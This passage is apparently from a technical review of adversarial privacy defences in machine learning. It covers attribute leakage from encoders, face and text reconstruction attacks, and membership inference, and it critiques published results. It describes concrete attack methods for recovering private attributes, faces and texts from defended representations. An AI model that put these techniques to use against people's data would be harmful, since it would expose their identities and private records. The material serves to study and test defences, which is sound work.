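| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The simulated attacker ended near 50% in every row, but the defence's effectiveness varied widely. It removed more than half of the leakage about race on the sentiment task, but only about a sixth of the leakage about gender.

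An attacker with 56% accuracy learns little about an author from one tweet, but people post many. If its mistakes on different tweets were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets by the same person would be right about 89% of the time. In practice, mistakes about the same person tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be lower.

Elazar and Goldberg also checked whether the encoder had only memorised how to remove race from its own training tweets. If so, attackers trained and tested on those tweets should have done no better than chance, but they predicted race with 62.2% accuracy in the sentiment task and 64.3% in the mention task. The original test had also put the attacker at a disadvantage, because it used the tweets on which the encoder had learned to remove race. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never seen, the attacker's accuracy in the sentiment task rose from 56.0%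 to 59.7%.

To find where the information survived, the researchers swapped the word vectors of a leaky encoder and a well-defended one. The attacker scored 67.8% on the leaky recurrent network with the defended word vectors and 59.3% on the reverse combination, so most of the leakage came from the recurrent network. Leakage was also linked to rare words, since tweets that nearly all of ten attackers classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers disagreed. Elazar and Goldberg suspect that rare words appear too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to neutralise them.

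They advise defenders not to trust the simulated attacker's score, and to verify it with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data.

### Bigger attackers, more attackers and resets

The obvious remedy is to strengthen the simulated attacker, and Elazar and Goldberg tried this in several ways. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raised the weight $\lambda$ on the privacy term, and trained against several attackers at once, each with different starting weights. They used several because each may detect a different trace of the secret, so the encoder has to remove them all. The fresh attacker kept its 300 units throughout. The table shows the fresh attacker's accuracy for some of these settings.

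| Simulated attacker | Race (sentiment task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| 8,000 hidden units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| $\lambda = 3$ instead of 1 | 60.2% | 56.4% | 56.3% |
| Five attackers | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Training against five attackers reduced leakage in every column but did not eliminate it. For race, leakage was higher with two attackers than with one, at 57.4%. Using more attackers or a larger $\lambda$ also made training unstable. With five attackers, the sentiment classifier stayed at chance for the first five passes over the data. It never learned the task with ten attackers, or with one attacker at $\lambda = 5$.

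At $\lambda = 3$, the simulated attacker's accuracy on race was within about 0.1 points of chance, but the fresh attacker reached 60.2%, which was higher than at $\lambda = 1$. A defender who tuned $\lambda$ by the simulated attacker's score would have chosen an encoder that leaked more. The differences of a point or so between other settings may be noise, since there is only one figure for each setting.

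Elazar and Goldberg also tried resetting the simulated attacker's weights every few passes, giving it a head start, adding hidden layers, and randomly switching off parts of the representation during training. None of these improved on the other methods. They then tested less balanced data, in which race was related to sentiment in an 80/20 split. On that data, larger simulated attackers increased the leakage from 60.6% to as much as 69.4%, while using five attackers reduced it to 58.6%.

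Resetting the attacker may work only if the encoder's training then pauses. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2018) proposes giving the attacker new random weights when the privacy measure stops improving. The encoder and task predictor then stay frozen until the new attacker is strong, and adversarial training resumes. The pause brings the attacker closer to the approximately optimal one that Hamm's filter requires at every step. Elazar and Goldberg describe no such pause.

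The same paper proposes using several attackers but working at each step only against the one that is currently most confident about the secret, whereas Elazar and Goldberg trained their encoder against all of them together. A follow-up, *Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition* (2019), reports that training against a single attacker led to clear "attacker overfitting", and that training against several gave better protection against unseen attackers.

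Another remedy, from Pittaluga and colleagues, trains the encoder to lower the attacker's confidence, whether the attacker's answer is right or wrong. They compared it on photographs of places with the usual updates, which reward the encoder for making the attacker confidently wrong. In one task, the encoder had to hide whether a photo showed an army base but still reveal whether it showed an airport terminal. In the other, it had to hide the airport terminal and reveal the army base. Random guessing is right half the time in both tasks.

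| Secret | Updates | Simulated attacker | Fresh attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army base | Usual | 51.1% | 83.9% |
| Army base | Confidence-lowering | 52.1% | 64.2% |
| Airport terminal | Usual | 50.1% | 84.4% |
| Airport terminal | Confidence-lowering | 53.6% | 73.9% |

The usual updates looked slightly better for both secrets when scored by the simulated attacker, but they were much worse against the fresh attacker. Pittaluga and colleagues also found that gradually lowering the encoder's learning rate while keeping the attacker's fixed made a significant difference, because the attacker could then adapt faster relative to the encoder. But an attacker still scored well above chance against even their best encoder, and other choices made training collapse. Without a special form of normalisation inside the encoder, many of its outputs became constant, so they revealed nothing private but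 were also useless.

### More attacker steps per round

The defender can also let the simulated attacker take more steps before each change to the encoder. Alsulaimawi and Liu (2026), in *Distributed Deep Variational Approach for Privacy-preserving Data Release*, measured the effect on pairs of handwritten digits. The task was to predict the sum of each pair, and the secret was whether that sum was odd or even. The results are in AUC, the probability that the attacker ranks a random odd case above a random even one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

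| Attacker steps per encoder step | Task AUC | Attacker's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.982 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.979 | 0.623 |
| 2 | 0.978 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 0.974 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.971 | 0.508 |

Alsulaimawi and Liu used fresh attackers for these numbers. Each was the same size as the simulated attacker and trained for 30 passes over the data, with no tuning. Earlier in the paper, they write that giving the simulated attacker enough capacity guarantees that information it cannot find is absent. In their limitations section, however, they concede that a much larger fresh attacker might find something.

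The choice of secret is a bigger problem. Alsulaimawi and Liu treat the sum and its parity as independent, but anyone who knows the sum knows whether it is odd. In their own threat model, the attacker receives the true task labels along with the representations, and can compute the parity whatever the encoder does.

Even if the attacker sees only the representation, the high task AUC does not show that the representation preserves the exact sum. Suppose an encoder revealed only which pair of neighbouring sums was correct, such as "8 or 9", and so hid the parity almost completely. A simple calculation with evenly distributed digits still gives an average AUC of about 0.97 over the 19 possible sums. The encoders with the lowest leakage may have done something similar.

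A second experiment in the paper gives a reason to doubt that the fresh attacker finds all the leakage. Alsulaimawi and Liu used synthetic data in which they could set the correlation between task and secret. At full correlation, the task AUC was 0.867 and the attacker's AUC was 0.592. If the task and the secret are both yes-or-no labels, full correlation makes them the same label, so the task predictor is itself an attacker with an AUC of 0.867. The paper describes the synthetic data only briefly, so the labels may not have been built this way. Any defender can still easily run this check by using the task predictor's answer as a guess at the secret.

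### Asking a different question

In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) studied speech recognition in which an encoder on the phone turns speech into a representation and a cloud service turns that into text. The representation should let the service recover the words but not identify the speaker.

The simulated attacker had to identify the speaker from a list of 251 people. Srivastava and colleagues first trained it against the undefended encoder so that it was already strong when adversarial training began. After adversarial training, they froze the encoder and trained the same attacker for five more passes over the data. This is a weaker check than training a fresh attacker, because the attacker starts from the weights it had when adversarial training ended.

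They then tested a different task, speaker verification, in which the attacker has one minute of speech from a suspect and must decide whether another recording comes from the same person. The training data for the encoder and the attacker included none of the 29 test speakers. Privacy is measured by the equal error rate, which is the attacker's error rate when he sets his threshold so that he wrongly accepts strangers as often as he wrongly rejects the right person. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower rate means less privacy.

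| What the attacker receives | Known speakers named correctly | Verification error, new speakers | Word errors in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audio features | 93.1% | 5.72% | not reported |
| Encoder without the defence | 46.3% | 23.07% | 10.9% |
| Encoder with privacy weight 0.5 | 6.4% | 21.97% | 12.5% |
| Encoder with privacy weight 2 | 2.5% | 19.56% | 12.5% |

The defence succeeded on the first measure, with accuracy close to the chance level of 0.4%. But on the second it made speakers slightly easier to recognise, as the verification error fell for both men and women. Training for speech recognition alone had raised this error from 5.72% to 23.07%, and the adversarial training reversed part of that increase.

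An attacker can verify that two recordings come from the same person without being able to name that person, because verification requires only that recordings of one voice have more similar representations than recordings of two different voices. If an encoder made every recording of Anna resemble Ben's old recordings, a classifier trained on the old representations would label her as Ben, but two recordings of Anna would still match each other. The encoder's training also covered only the 251 people on the list, so nothing penalised it for revealing how a new person's voice differs from everyone else's.

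Srivastava and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including an attacker that was not built for verification, its limited capacity, and too few speakers in the adversarial training. They did not test which was responsible. The two measurements also differ in training data, not only in the question they address. The verification system was trained from scratch on about 1,400 hours of audio (much of it copies with added noise), while the simulated attacker had about 97 hours. Some of the contrast between the two columns may therefore come from a better-trained attacker. This does not affect the rise in recognisability, because the same verification method was used against every encoder.

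An attacker can also target attributes the defender never considered. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) finds that a model can learn to recognise sensitive attributes that do not appear in its training data, and concludes that no known technique could remove them. For attributes that the defender did try to remove, stronger removal did not help. The paper also describes an attack called de-censoring, in which a small network transforms the defended representation to make inference easier, and the attacker then infers the secret from the transformed version.

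### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer defences have not closed the gap between simulated and fresh attackers. Chen and colleagues attacked six adversarially trained defences, including Huang and colleagues' generative adversarial privacy, using motion-sensor records. The task was to recognise a person's activity, and the hidden attributes were gender and identity. They scored attackers by normalised accuracy gain, which rises with an attacker's accuracy.

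| Secret | Simulated attacker's score, across the six defences | Fresh attacker's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.0% to 18.2% | 56.0% to 65.7% |
| Identity | 0.0% to 7.3% | 30.8% to 49.8% |

Generative adversarial privacy scored 0.0% on both secrets against its simulated attacker, but 64.2% and 49.5% against a fresh one. For gender, the four defences with the best simulated scores, all under 2%, leaked the most to the fresh attacker. The two with the worst simulated scores leaked the least, although their results varied a lot between runs. Chen and colleagues ran this experiment to motivate their own method, which replaces each record with a randomly chosen real one and uses no adversarial training. They therefore had an interest in the older defences failing, but their attack was an ordinary classifier with what they call a moderate setup.

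In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (September 2026), Eid, Slim and colleagues report a re-audit that varied the strength of the fresh attacker. They study encoders that send photographs of faces over a noisy channel, where the receiver should learn whether the person is smiling but not the person's gender. Their own defence adds a calculated step called concept erasure to adversarial training. This step removes the directions in which the average representations of men and women differ, and recalculates those directions every five passes while the encoder trains.

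Each frozen encoder was attacked twice. The second attacker was wider and deeper than the first and was trained for ten times as many passes, with four learning rates tried. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Defence | First attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Maximum-entropy training (Roy and Boddeti's method) | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| Concept erasure during training | 55.2% | 53.5% |

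The stronger attacker learned more about gender from the first two encoders but not from the third, and Eid and colleagues conclude that their defence is more robust. But they also report that an attacker who knows only whether the person is smiling guesses gender correctly 58.0% of the time. About 58% of the photographs show women, so always answering "woman" is right about as often. Every attacker in the table did worse than that, so the differences between them are weak evidence about which encoder leaks more.

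The fall from 55.2% to 53.5% is also not a gain in privacy, since an attacker with the stronger network could have used the weaker one instead. Eid and colleagues acknowledge that part of the fall comes from their procedure, which chose the learning rate by accuracy on the attacker's own training data and can overfit. They reply that accuracy rose on the other encoders under the same procedure. In a separate test, another deeper attacker reached 57.8% against their defence, with a spread of 5.3 points between runs.

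The clearest result in Eid and colleagues' comparison is that ordinary adversarial training leaked more than no privacy training at all. A fresh attacker recovered gender 70.6% of the time from an encoder trained with a gradient reversal layer, compared with 56.9% from an encoder with no privacy training. The gradient reversal encoder also leaked the most in a speech experiment, where the secret was which of ten groups of similar voices the speaker belonged to. There the attacker was right 28.3% of the time, against 23.3% with no defence and 25.1% for always naming the largest group. Eid and colleagues do not explain this. One possible reason is that an encoder that wins by misleading its opponent has to keep a strong signal about the secret to do so, as in the $\theta w$ game, where the encoder keeps pushing its code past zero.

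### Defences that held

Some defences survived a stronger attacker. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) modifies maximum-entropy training to concentrate on the people who look most alike, rather than treating all identities equally, because confusing two very different faces achieves little.

The test used photographs of about 10,000 celebrities. The task was to predict facial attributes such as glasses, and the secret was the person's identity. A newly trained attacker identified the right person 0.7% of the time, and one with about twice the capacity did so 0.9% of the time. The rate was 75.1% without any privacy training and 6.1% with ordinary entropy. The defence lowered task accuracy by about one point.

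An accuracy of 0.9% is still about 90 times better than guessing among 10,000 people. Some of this advantage is unavoidable, because the released attributes shorten the list of candidates. Klein and Nabi tried only two sizes of attacker, and they write that nobody can guarantee privacy against *any* unseen attacker.

In the second experiment, the attacker found almost nothing beyond what the task itself reveals. The dataset contained small images of 100 kinds of object, divided into 20 groups of five. The task was to identify the group, and the secret was the exact kind. The attacker identified the kind 16% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. But the released representation gives the correct group 82% of the time, so an attacker who reads the group and picks one of its five kinds at random is right $0.82 \times 0.2 \approx 16\%$ of the time. No defence could have made the attacker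 much less accurate at the same task accuracy.

*FairNVT* (2026) reports another partial success. Its defence divides an image classifier's representation into a part for the task and a part for the sensitive attribute, and adds random noise to the second. Attackers with extra hidden layers recovered more of the attribute than smaller ones, but the defence still made it much harder to predict. The protection weakened when the representation contained an average of several independently noised copies, because averaging cancels part of the noise. An attacker who obtains several releases of the same photo, each with fresh noise, could average them in the same way.

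## Experiments on rebuilding the input from its representation

An inversion attack tries to rebuild the whole photo from its representation, rather than infer one attribute. (The term also refers to attacks that recover typical training faces from a trained classifier, which are covered in the next section.) Most defences against rebuilding the photo use the usual min-max training, in which the simulated attacker is a network that does the rebuilding.

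### Two ways to rebuild a face

The black-box attack only requires the ability to run the encoder, like the attack that *LBFTI* describes on face-recognition systems. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the attacker trains a decoder $A$ to rebuild public face photos $x'$ from their representations:

$$\min_{A}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|A(E(x')) - x'\|^2$$

The attacker trains the decoder without the victim's photos. After intercepting the victim's representation, the attacker can reconstruct a face with a single pass through the decoder.

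The white-box attack uses the encoder's weights, which every user receives with the app. The attacker first trains an image generator $G$ on public photos, so that any list of random numbers $u$ produces a realistic face $G(u)$. He then searches for the face whose representation is closest to the intercepted one, $z$:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\; \|z - E(G(u))\|$$

The generator restricts the search to plausible faces. A search over raw pixels often produces an image that matches the representation but is unrecognizable.

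The better attack varied by dataset. On undefended representations of celebrity photos (the CelebA dataset), the white-box search succeeded 49% of the time and the decoder 34%. On the LFW face photos, the decoder succeeded 93% of the time and the white-box search 82%. A hybrid that starts from the decoder's picture and adjusts its pixels until its representation matches the target reached 98%.

These percentages are identification accuracies, the share of rebuilt faces that a face recogniser named correctly. Wang and colleagues trained the recogniser on other photos of the same people. A real attacker would not have it, but it stands in for anyone who might know the person's face. Because the recogniser can be fooled, Wang and colleagues also report a measure of image similarity and a test with human judges. For example, LowKey, a tool that alters photos slightly to defeat face recognition,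 kept the accuracy on rebuilt LFW faces low, yet the rebuilt images were as similar to the originals as those from unprotected photos.

### A common form for the defences

Wang and colleagues write the adversarial defences in one form. With $d$ for whatever the defender controls and $a$ for the simulated attacker, training looks for a pair in which

$$d^* = \arg\min_{d}\; L_{\text{privacy}}(d, a^*) + \beta\, L_{\text{utility}}(d), \qquad a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; L_{\text{attacker}}(d^*, a)$$

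The table shows how four defences fill it in. Wang and colleagues use "Adv Learning" as their label for a 2020 method that trains an encoder against a decoder.

| Defence | What the defender changes | Simulated attacker | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv Learning | Encoder and task predictor | Decoder | Minus the decoder's error |
| Disco | The same, plus a network that masks leaky parts of the representation | Decoder | Minus the decoder's error |
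| TIPRDC | Encoder | Classifier that predicts the secret | Minus the classifier's loss |
| Crafter | Each representation, one batch at a time | Search through an image generator | Distance between the rebuilt faces and random faces |

In the first three rows, the privacy loss is the attacker's loss with the sign reversed. If training stops at a pair $(\hat d, \hat a)$ and another decoder has a lower error than $\hat a$ against the same encoder, the true privacy loss is higher than the reported one by exactly the difference in error. Wang and colleagues point out that none of the three methods ensures that $\hat a$ is the strongest attacker when training stops. An attacker can then keep training against the fixed encoder.

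In their attack, the attacker runs public photos through the defended encoder and keeps training the decoder on the resulting pairs. This requires no new architecture or private data. It is a milder version of the fresh-attacker test on hidden attributes, because the decoder starts from its old weights and any weaknesses they carry.

### What happened when the decoder kept training

Against the ordinary decoder, faces rebuilt from Adv Learning's representations were harder to identify and less similar to the originals than those rebuilt from Crafter's. As the decoder trained further, identifiability and similarity rose sharply for Adv Learning and ended well above Crafter's on both CelebA and LFW.

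With Disco on LFW, the recogniser at first identified none of the rebuilt faces. After further training, it identified 47% of them at a privacy weight of 0.8, 60% at 0.6 and 63% at 0.2, compared with 93% without any defence. Disco therefore still removed about a third to a half of the attacker's success, but a defender who relied on the first measurement would have reported perfect privacy. On CelebA, Disco reduced the task predictor to little better than guessing at every setting, and Wang and colleagues left Disco out of the comparison.

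Adv Learning also failed against a white-box search, an attack that needs no decoder. On CelebA, the search still identified about 30% of faces, compared with 49% without a defence, and the defence lowered the task's AUC by 0.20. The encoder had been trained against a decoder, whereas this attack searches through a generator.

The attacker's accuracy against TIPRDC on CelebA rose by more than 15 points within 70 passes over the data. At every setting it ended above 40%, about what the attacker gets from unprotected representations. This result is weaker evidence about stopping too early than the other two, because TIPRDC's simulated attacker is a classifier and its encoder never trained against a decoder. Its designers had also tested it on yes-or-no attributes such as gender, whereas Wang and colleagues used it to hide identity. They attribute the result to a conflict between TIPRDC's two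 goals. To support tasks that nobody has specified yet, it rewards the encoder for keeping as much information about the photo as possible, and much of that information is about whose face the photo shows.

### Crafter's alternative

Wang and colleagues argue that pushing a representation away from the private face lets the attacker adapt. Their system, Crafter, instead pulls the rebuilt face towards a public one. It leaves the encoder unchanged and adjusts each representation on the user's device before release.

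The adjustment starts from the ordinary representation $E(x)$. Crafter runs the white-box search on it, as an attacker would, and gets a rebuilt face. It does this for a batch of photos and compares the rebuilt faces with random faces from the same generator, which belong to nobody in particular. Then it changes the representations $\tilde z$ a little to bring the two groups closer together, runs the search again, and repeats this several hundred times:

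$$\min_{\tilde z}\; D\big(G(u^*(\tilde z)),\, G(u_{\text{random}})\big) + \beta\,\|\tilde z - E(x)\|$$

$D$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one group of images has to shift to become the other. A second network estimates it during the adjustment. The last term keeps the released numbers close to the original ones, so the hair-colour predictor still works. A larger $\beta$ therefore means better predictions and less privacy.

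The difficulty is that $u^*$, the result of the attacker's search, changes whenever $\tilde z$ changes. Crafter calculates how. At the end of a search, the slope of the matching error $L = \|\tilde z - E(G(u))\|$ with respect to $u$ is zero, and it has to stay zero when $\tilde z$ moves slightly. This condition gives

$$\frac{\partial u^*}{\partial \tilde z} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial u^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial u\,\partial \tilde z}$$

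Crafter approximates the inverse matrix with a series of 150 terms. It therefore acts like the leader in a Stackelberg game, but it accounts only for the response of one search through one generator, and other attackers may respond differently.

Wang and colleagues also argue that continued training cannot help an attacker against Crafter. An attacker who trains on crafted representations has to learn which real face goes with which random face, and if the two are independent, there is nothing to learn. I think this argument is too strong as stated. The crafted representations have to stay near the originals for the service to work, so they cannot be independent of the user's photo. Crafter's changes hide the face from a particular kind of search, but experiments are needed to test whether they also hide it from a new decoder.

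### How Crafter did in its designers' tests

With $\beta = 1$ on CelebA, the white-box attacker's accuracy fell from 49.2% to 8.6%, and the task's AUC fell by 0.05. When the decoder kept training on crafted representations, its accuracy stayed level or fell, whereas it had risen against Adv Learning. The attacker's accuracy changed by less than three points across two generator designs and several sizes. An attacker using StyleGAN, a more advanced generator, identified nobody on CelebA.

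In another attack, the attacker averages several releases of the same photos. Crafter compares each batch with a new set of random faces, so it alters the same photo differently each time. Averaging cancels part of these alterations, much as it cancelled the noise in FairNVT. Wang and colleagues released the same batch of 64 photos five times. To counter the attack, they shuffle the photos within the batch before each release, so the attacker averages the representations of different people. The table gives identification accuracy on CelebA.

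| $\beta$ | One release | Average of five releases | Average of five shuffled releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0% | 10.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 8.6% | 20.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 26.6% | 0.5% |

The zeros in the last column make shuffling look more private than it is, because an attacker who knows about the shuffling can use only one of the five releases, which puts him back in the second column. He might also undo the shuffling. Every release of a photo stays close to the same original representation, so two releases of one photo may well be closer to each other than to anyone else's, and he could then match them up before averaging. The test in the table does not cover this attack. Shuffling also needs a reasonably large batch, so for small batches Crafter stores its first release and resends it.

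Two further tests gave the attacker some knowledge of the victims. Giving the attacker's generator a tenth of each person's private photos raised accuracy only from 8.6% to 10.9% at $\beta = 1$. Skipping the rebuilding helped more. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the *original* representations of named people and applied it to their crafted ones. It was right 9.4%, 18.0% and 21.1% of the time at the three settings. They consider this exposure avoidable, since users have no reason to publish named representations. But anyone with the encoder can produce them from named photos, and many people have named photos online. Crafter's designers excluded that attacker, arguing that someone who already has several photos of the victim has done the harm. But this attacker matters a good deal for a service that promises not to learn who is using it. The attacker could also run Crafter on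 the named photos and train on the crafted representations, which should work better than training on the originals.

In the human test, 35 people each answered ten questions about rebuilt LFW faces, choosing which of four people a face belonged to or answering "none of these". Wang and colleagues report a score of 0.251 on a combined measure of precision and recall, where guessing gives 0.200, and conclude that the defence works. Of the 350 answers, 91 (26%) were right, so the participants did slightly better than guessing.

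Crafter is also slow, taking 27 to 54 seconds per LFW photo on a high-end graphics card, and it would take longer on a phone.

In all these tests, the people who designed Crafter also chose the attacks. Crafter acknowledges that passing the tests does not make the defence bullet-proof and that a more advanced attack may break it. It also sensibly proposes scoring a defence by the highest accuracy that any attack achieves against it.

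### A decoder that repairs the representation first

An attack from 2022 shows why one decoder's failure to rebuild the input is weak evidence of privacy. In *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, Yang, Li and colleagues studied systems where a phone runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest. They attacked adversarial training against a decoder and two simpler defences, adding random noise to the representation and setting a random share of its numbers to zero.

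A plain decoder trained on the defended representations did poorly, so they gave the attacker an intermediate target. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker trains his own copy of the whole network on his own photos, with no defence. This copy shows what a clean representation of each photo looks like.
2. He runs the same photos through the defended encoder and trains a second network, the distiller, to turn each defended representation into the clean one.
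3. He trains a decoder to rebuild the photo from the distiller's output, alternating between this step and the previous one.

The distiller and the decoder together form a larger decoder with a better training signal. The attack extends de-censoring from single attributes to whole photos.

The table shows the results on CelebA against adversarial training. The score is structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

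| Where the phone's part of the network ends | No defence | Defence, plain decoder | Defence, distiller and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional block | 0.785 | 0.370 | 0.618 |
| Third convolutional block | 0.698 | 0.331 | 0.452 |
| Fourth convolutional block | 0.625 | 0.369 | 0.417 |
| Average pooling | 0.551 | 0.405 | 0.420 |
| First fully connected layer | 0.452 | 0.399 | 0.397 |

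In the first row, the distiller recovered more than half of the similarity that the defence had removed and cut the mean squared pixel error from 0.124 to 0.032. At the same depth, the attack also cut the error against the two simpler defences, by 48% for noise and 41% for zeroing.

The attack gained almost nothing at the two deepest points. Yang and colleagues explain that deeper layers keep less spatial detail, and they advise running at least one fully connected layer on the phone. In the last row, though, the undefended representation gives only 0.452, so most of the protection there comes from depth and adversarial training adds little. The scores near 0.4 may be roughly what a generic face would get for any victim. Yang and colleagues report no error bars, so the small differences in the lower rows are hard to interpret.

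Strengthening the defence helped somewhat. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of objects, raising the privacy weight from 1 to 5 lowered the distiller's result at the first block from 0.950 to 0.490, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on its task from 83.1% to 76.5%. The attacker does not need to know the network's design. When the target was VGG-16, a standard image network, copies built on two other designs worked about as well as a copy of the same design. The attacker does need photos similar to the victims', which in these experiments came from the same dataset.

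### TrustCLIP: a defence against an image generator

Designers of recent defenses test their own methods against adaptive decoders. *TrustCLIP* (Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) protects the output of CLIP, a widely used image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. The test attack uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, with an add-on that lets it generate images from CLIP representations.

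TrustCLIP inserts a small trainable layer after CLIP and trains it to preserve task performance while making the generator's reconstructions worse. Athanasiou and colleagues keep the generator frozen to avoid the instability of alternating min-max training. But the layer then learns to defeat an attacker that never adapts, so the evidence for privacy depends on the test run after training.

Athanasiou and colleagues retrained the add-on on the protected representations of photographs of places. They scored the rebuilt pictures by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher means closer to the original. The retrained attacker reached 11.04, barely above the frozen one's 10.62 and well below the 13.58 the same kind of attacker got from unprotected representations. With protection, accuracy in recognising the type of place fell by only about half a point in the best setting. They also tried larger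 add-ons, training runs up to ten times as long and different learning rates, and found almost no further gain. They take this as strong evidence that the attacker is close to its theoretical limit.

The defence looks weaker against a plain decoder tested in the same paper, a fairly small network that outputs an image in one pass, without Stable Diffusion. The decoder scored 14.40 on unprotected representations and 13.77 on protected ones. Athanasiou and colleagues call the attack a failure because its pictures are far from faithful in both cases. But the defence lowered the decoder's score by only 0.63, and 13.77 is still higher than their main attacker's score without the defence. The ratio does favour blurry images, which a plain decoder tends to produce. DreamSim measures how different two images look to people, so a lower score means a better attack. On protected representations, the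 plain decoder scored 0.45 and the generator 0.80. By both measures, the small decoder was the strongest attacker tested on protected representations. The generator scored 0.21 without protection, so TrustCLIP does hide something, though less than the comparison between generators suggests.

No decoder can recover more than the representation contains. Athanasiou and colleagues conclude from this that the failure of such different attackers shows the information is gone, but that does not follow. The protective layer adds a learned correction to its input. If the corrections for any two inputs always differ by less than the inputs do, the layer is exactly reversible and destroys no information. Whether TrustCLIP's trained layer has this property is unknown, but the design does not rule it out.

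In a separate test on celebrity photos, a face detector found a face in 70.2% of the pictures rebuilt from plain CLIP representations and in 19.8% of those rebuilt from protected ones, while a simple classifier's accuracy on hair colour fell only from 91.4% to 89.9%. That is close to what the hair-colour app needs. However, the faces rebuilt from unprotected representations matched the right person only marginally better than chance, so this attacker could not have revealed identities even without TrustCLIP. Testing whether TrustCLIP hides identities would require an attacker who can recover them from unprotected representations.

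In a system that answers questions about images, the default version of TrustCLIP protected much less. The generator's DreamSim score rose only from 0.32 to 0.39, and accuracy at counting objects and reading text dropped by 12% to 15%.

### MixGuard: hiding a text among others

*The Art of Mixology* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents MixGuard, which protects text without a min-max game. It is for a client with little computing power who adapts a language model to private data on someone else's server. The client keeps the first and last layers and the server runs the middle ones, so the server receives a representation of every private text.

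The scheme's privacy comes from fresh secrets that the server never sees. For each private text, the client also encodes several unrelated texts. It multiplies the whole set of representations by secret random matrices and sends the server a few mixtures. The server runs its layers on each mixture and returns the results. The client then undoes the mixing to approximate what the server would have produced for the private text alone. Because the server's layers are not linear, this leaves an error, which a small calibration network trained on public text corrects. The client also inserts secret tokens into the text and adds noise to the gradients it sends back.

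Chen and colleagues scored reconstruction from 0 to 1 by how far the word sequence of the rebuilt text overlapped with the original. On school maths problems, with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, an attack that inverts the representations scored 0.760 without a defence and 0.042 with MixGuard. The score of an attack that works from the gradients fell from 0.743 to 0.303. The model solved 45.5% of the problems after training with MixGuard and 46.9% after ordinary training.

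They then trained adaptive attackers with access to the method but not the secrets. Each attacker is a network trained to output the private text's representation from the mixtures. The table shows results on the maths problems for the better of two ways of processing the mixtures.

| How the attacker trains | Word overlap |
|---|---|
| During the calibration stage, on public texts whose plain representations the server also receives | 0.147 |
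| Offline, on other texts, with simulated matrices and randomly chosen secret tokens | 0.032 |
| Offline, on other texts, with simulated matrices and no secret tokens | 0.292 |

Imitating the defence more fully made the attack less effective. The attacker who left out the tokens scored about nine times as high as the one who guessed them, and about seven times as high as the standard inversion attack. An evaluation with only the more faithful imitation would have shown almost no leakage. All three attackers worked only from the mixtures, although the gradients had leaked more in the earlier tests.

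The mixing may allow another attack. The client has to be able to recover the private representation, so some weighted sum of the mixtures must equal it exactly. The server lacks only the weights, one for each mixture, and Chen and colleagues used three mixtures when they varied the number of texts in the mix. Training usually goes over the data several times, and when the same text returns with fresh secrets, its representation is also a weighted sum of the three new mixtures. The weighted sums of the old mixtures and those of the new ones will generally share only the direction of the private representation, which ordinary linear algebra can find. In practice the match would be inexact, because training changes the client's layers between passes and the representations of different texts resemble each other. The adaptive attackers in the table use one set of mixtures at a time, so their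 scores do not show how much a server could learn by combining several.

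## Experiments on what a trained model reveals about its training data

A defender who never releases a photo or its representation can still leak private data by releasing a model trained on it. In a *membership inference* attack, an attacker who already has someone's record submits it to the trained classifier and uses the output probabilities to guess whether the record was in the training set. As in the hospital example, a correct "yes" can reveal a diagnosis.

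The attack works because classifiers usually do better on records they have trained on. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, trained a network on 10,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 procedures each patient had. It was right on 81.0% of those records but only 52.3% of new ones, so a confident, correct prediction is a sign that the record was in the training set. To measure how strong a sign it is, the attacker can train a *shadow model*, an imitation of the target, on similar records. He knows which records the shadow model trained on, so he can compare its outputs on those records with its outputs on others. He then uses the difference to set a rule for identifying training records and applies that rule to the target.

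### Adversarial regularisation

Nasr and colleagues call their min-max defence adversarial regularisation. The classifier $f$ plays against an attack network $h$, whose output is the probability that a record belongs to the training set $D$. The defender also needs a reference set $D'$ of similar records that the classifier does not train on. The attack network's gain is

$$G_f(h) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[\ln h] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D'}[\ln(1-h)]$$

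An attack network that always answers one half has a gain of −0.693, and a perfect one has a gain of 0. The defender looks for the classifier that solves

$$\min_f \Big( L_D(f) + \lambda \max_h G_f(h) \Big)$$

where $L_D$ is the classifier's prediction error on the training set. In each round, the attack network takes several steps up its gain, each on a new batch of training records and an equally large batch of reference records. The classifier then takes one step on a fresh batch of training records. This step lowers its prediction error plus $\lambda \ln h$, so it also makes the attack network less sure that those records are members.

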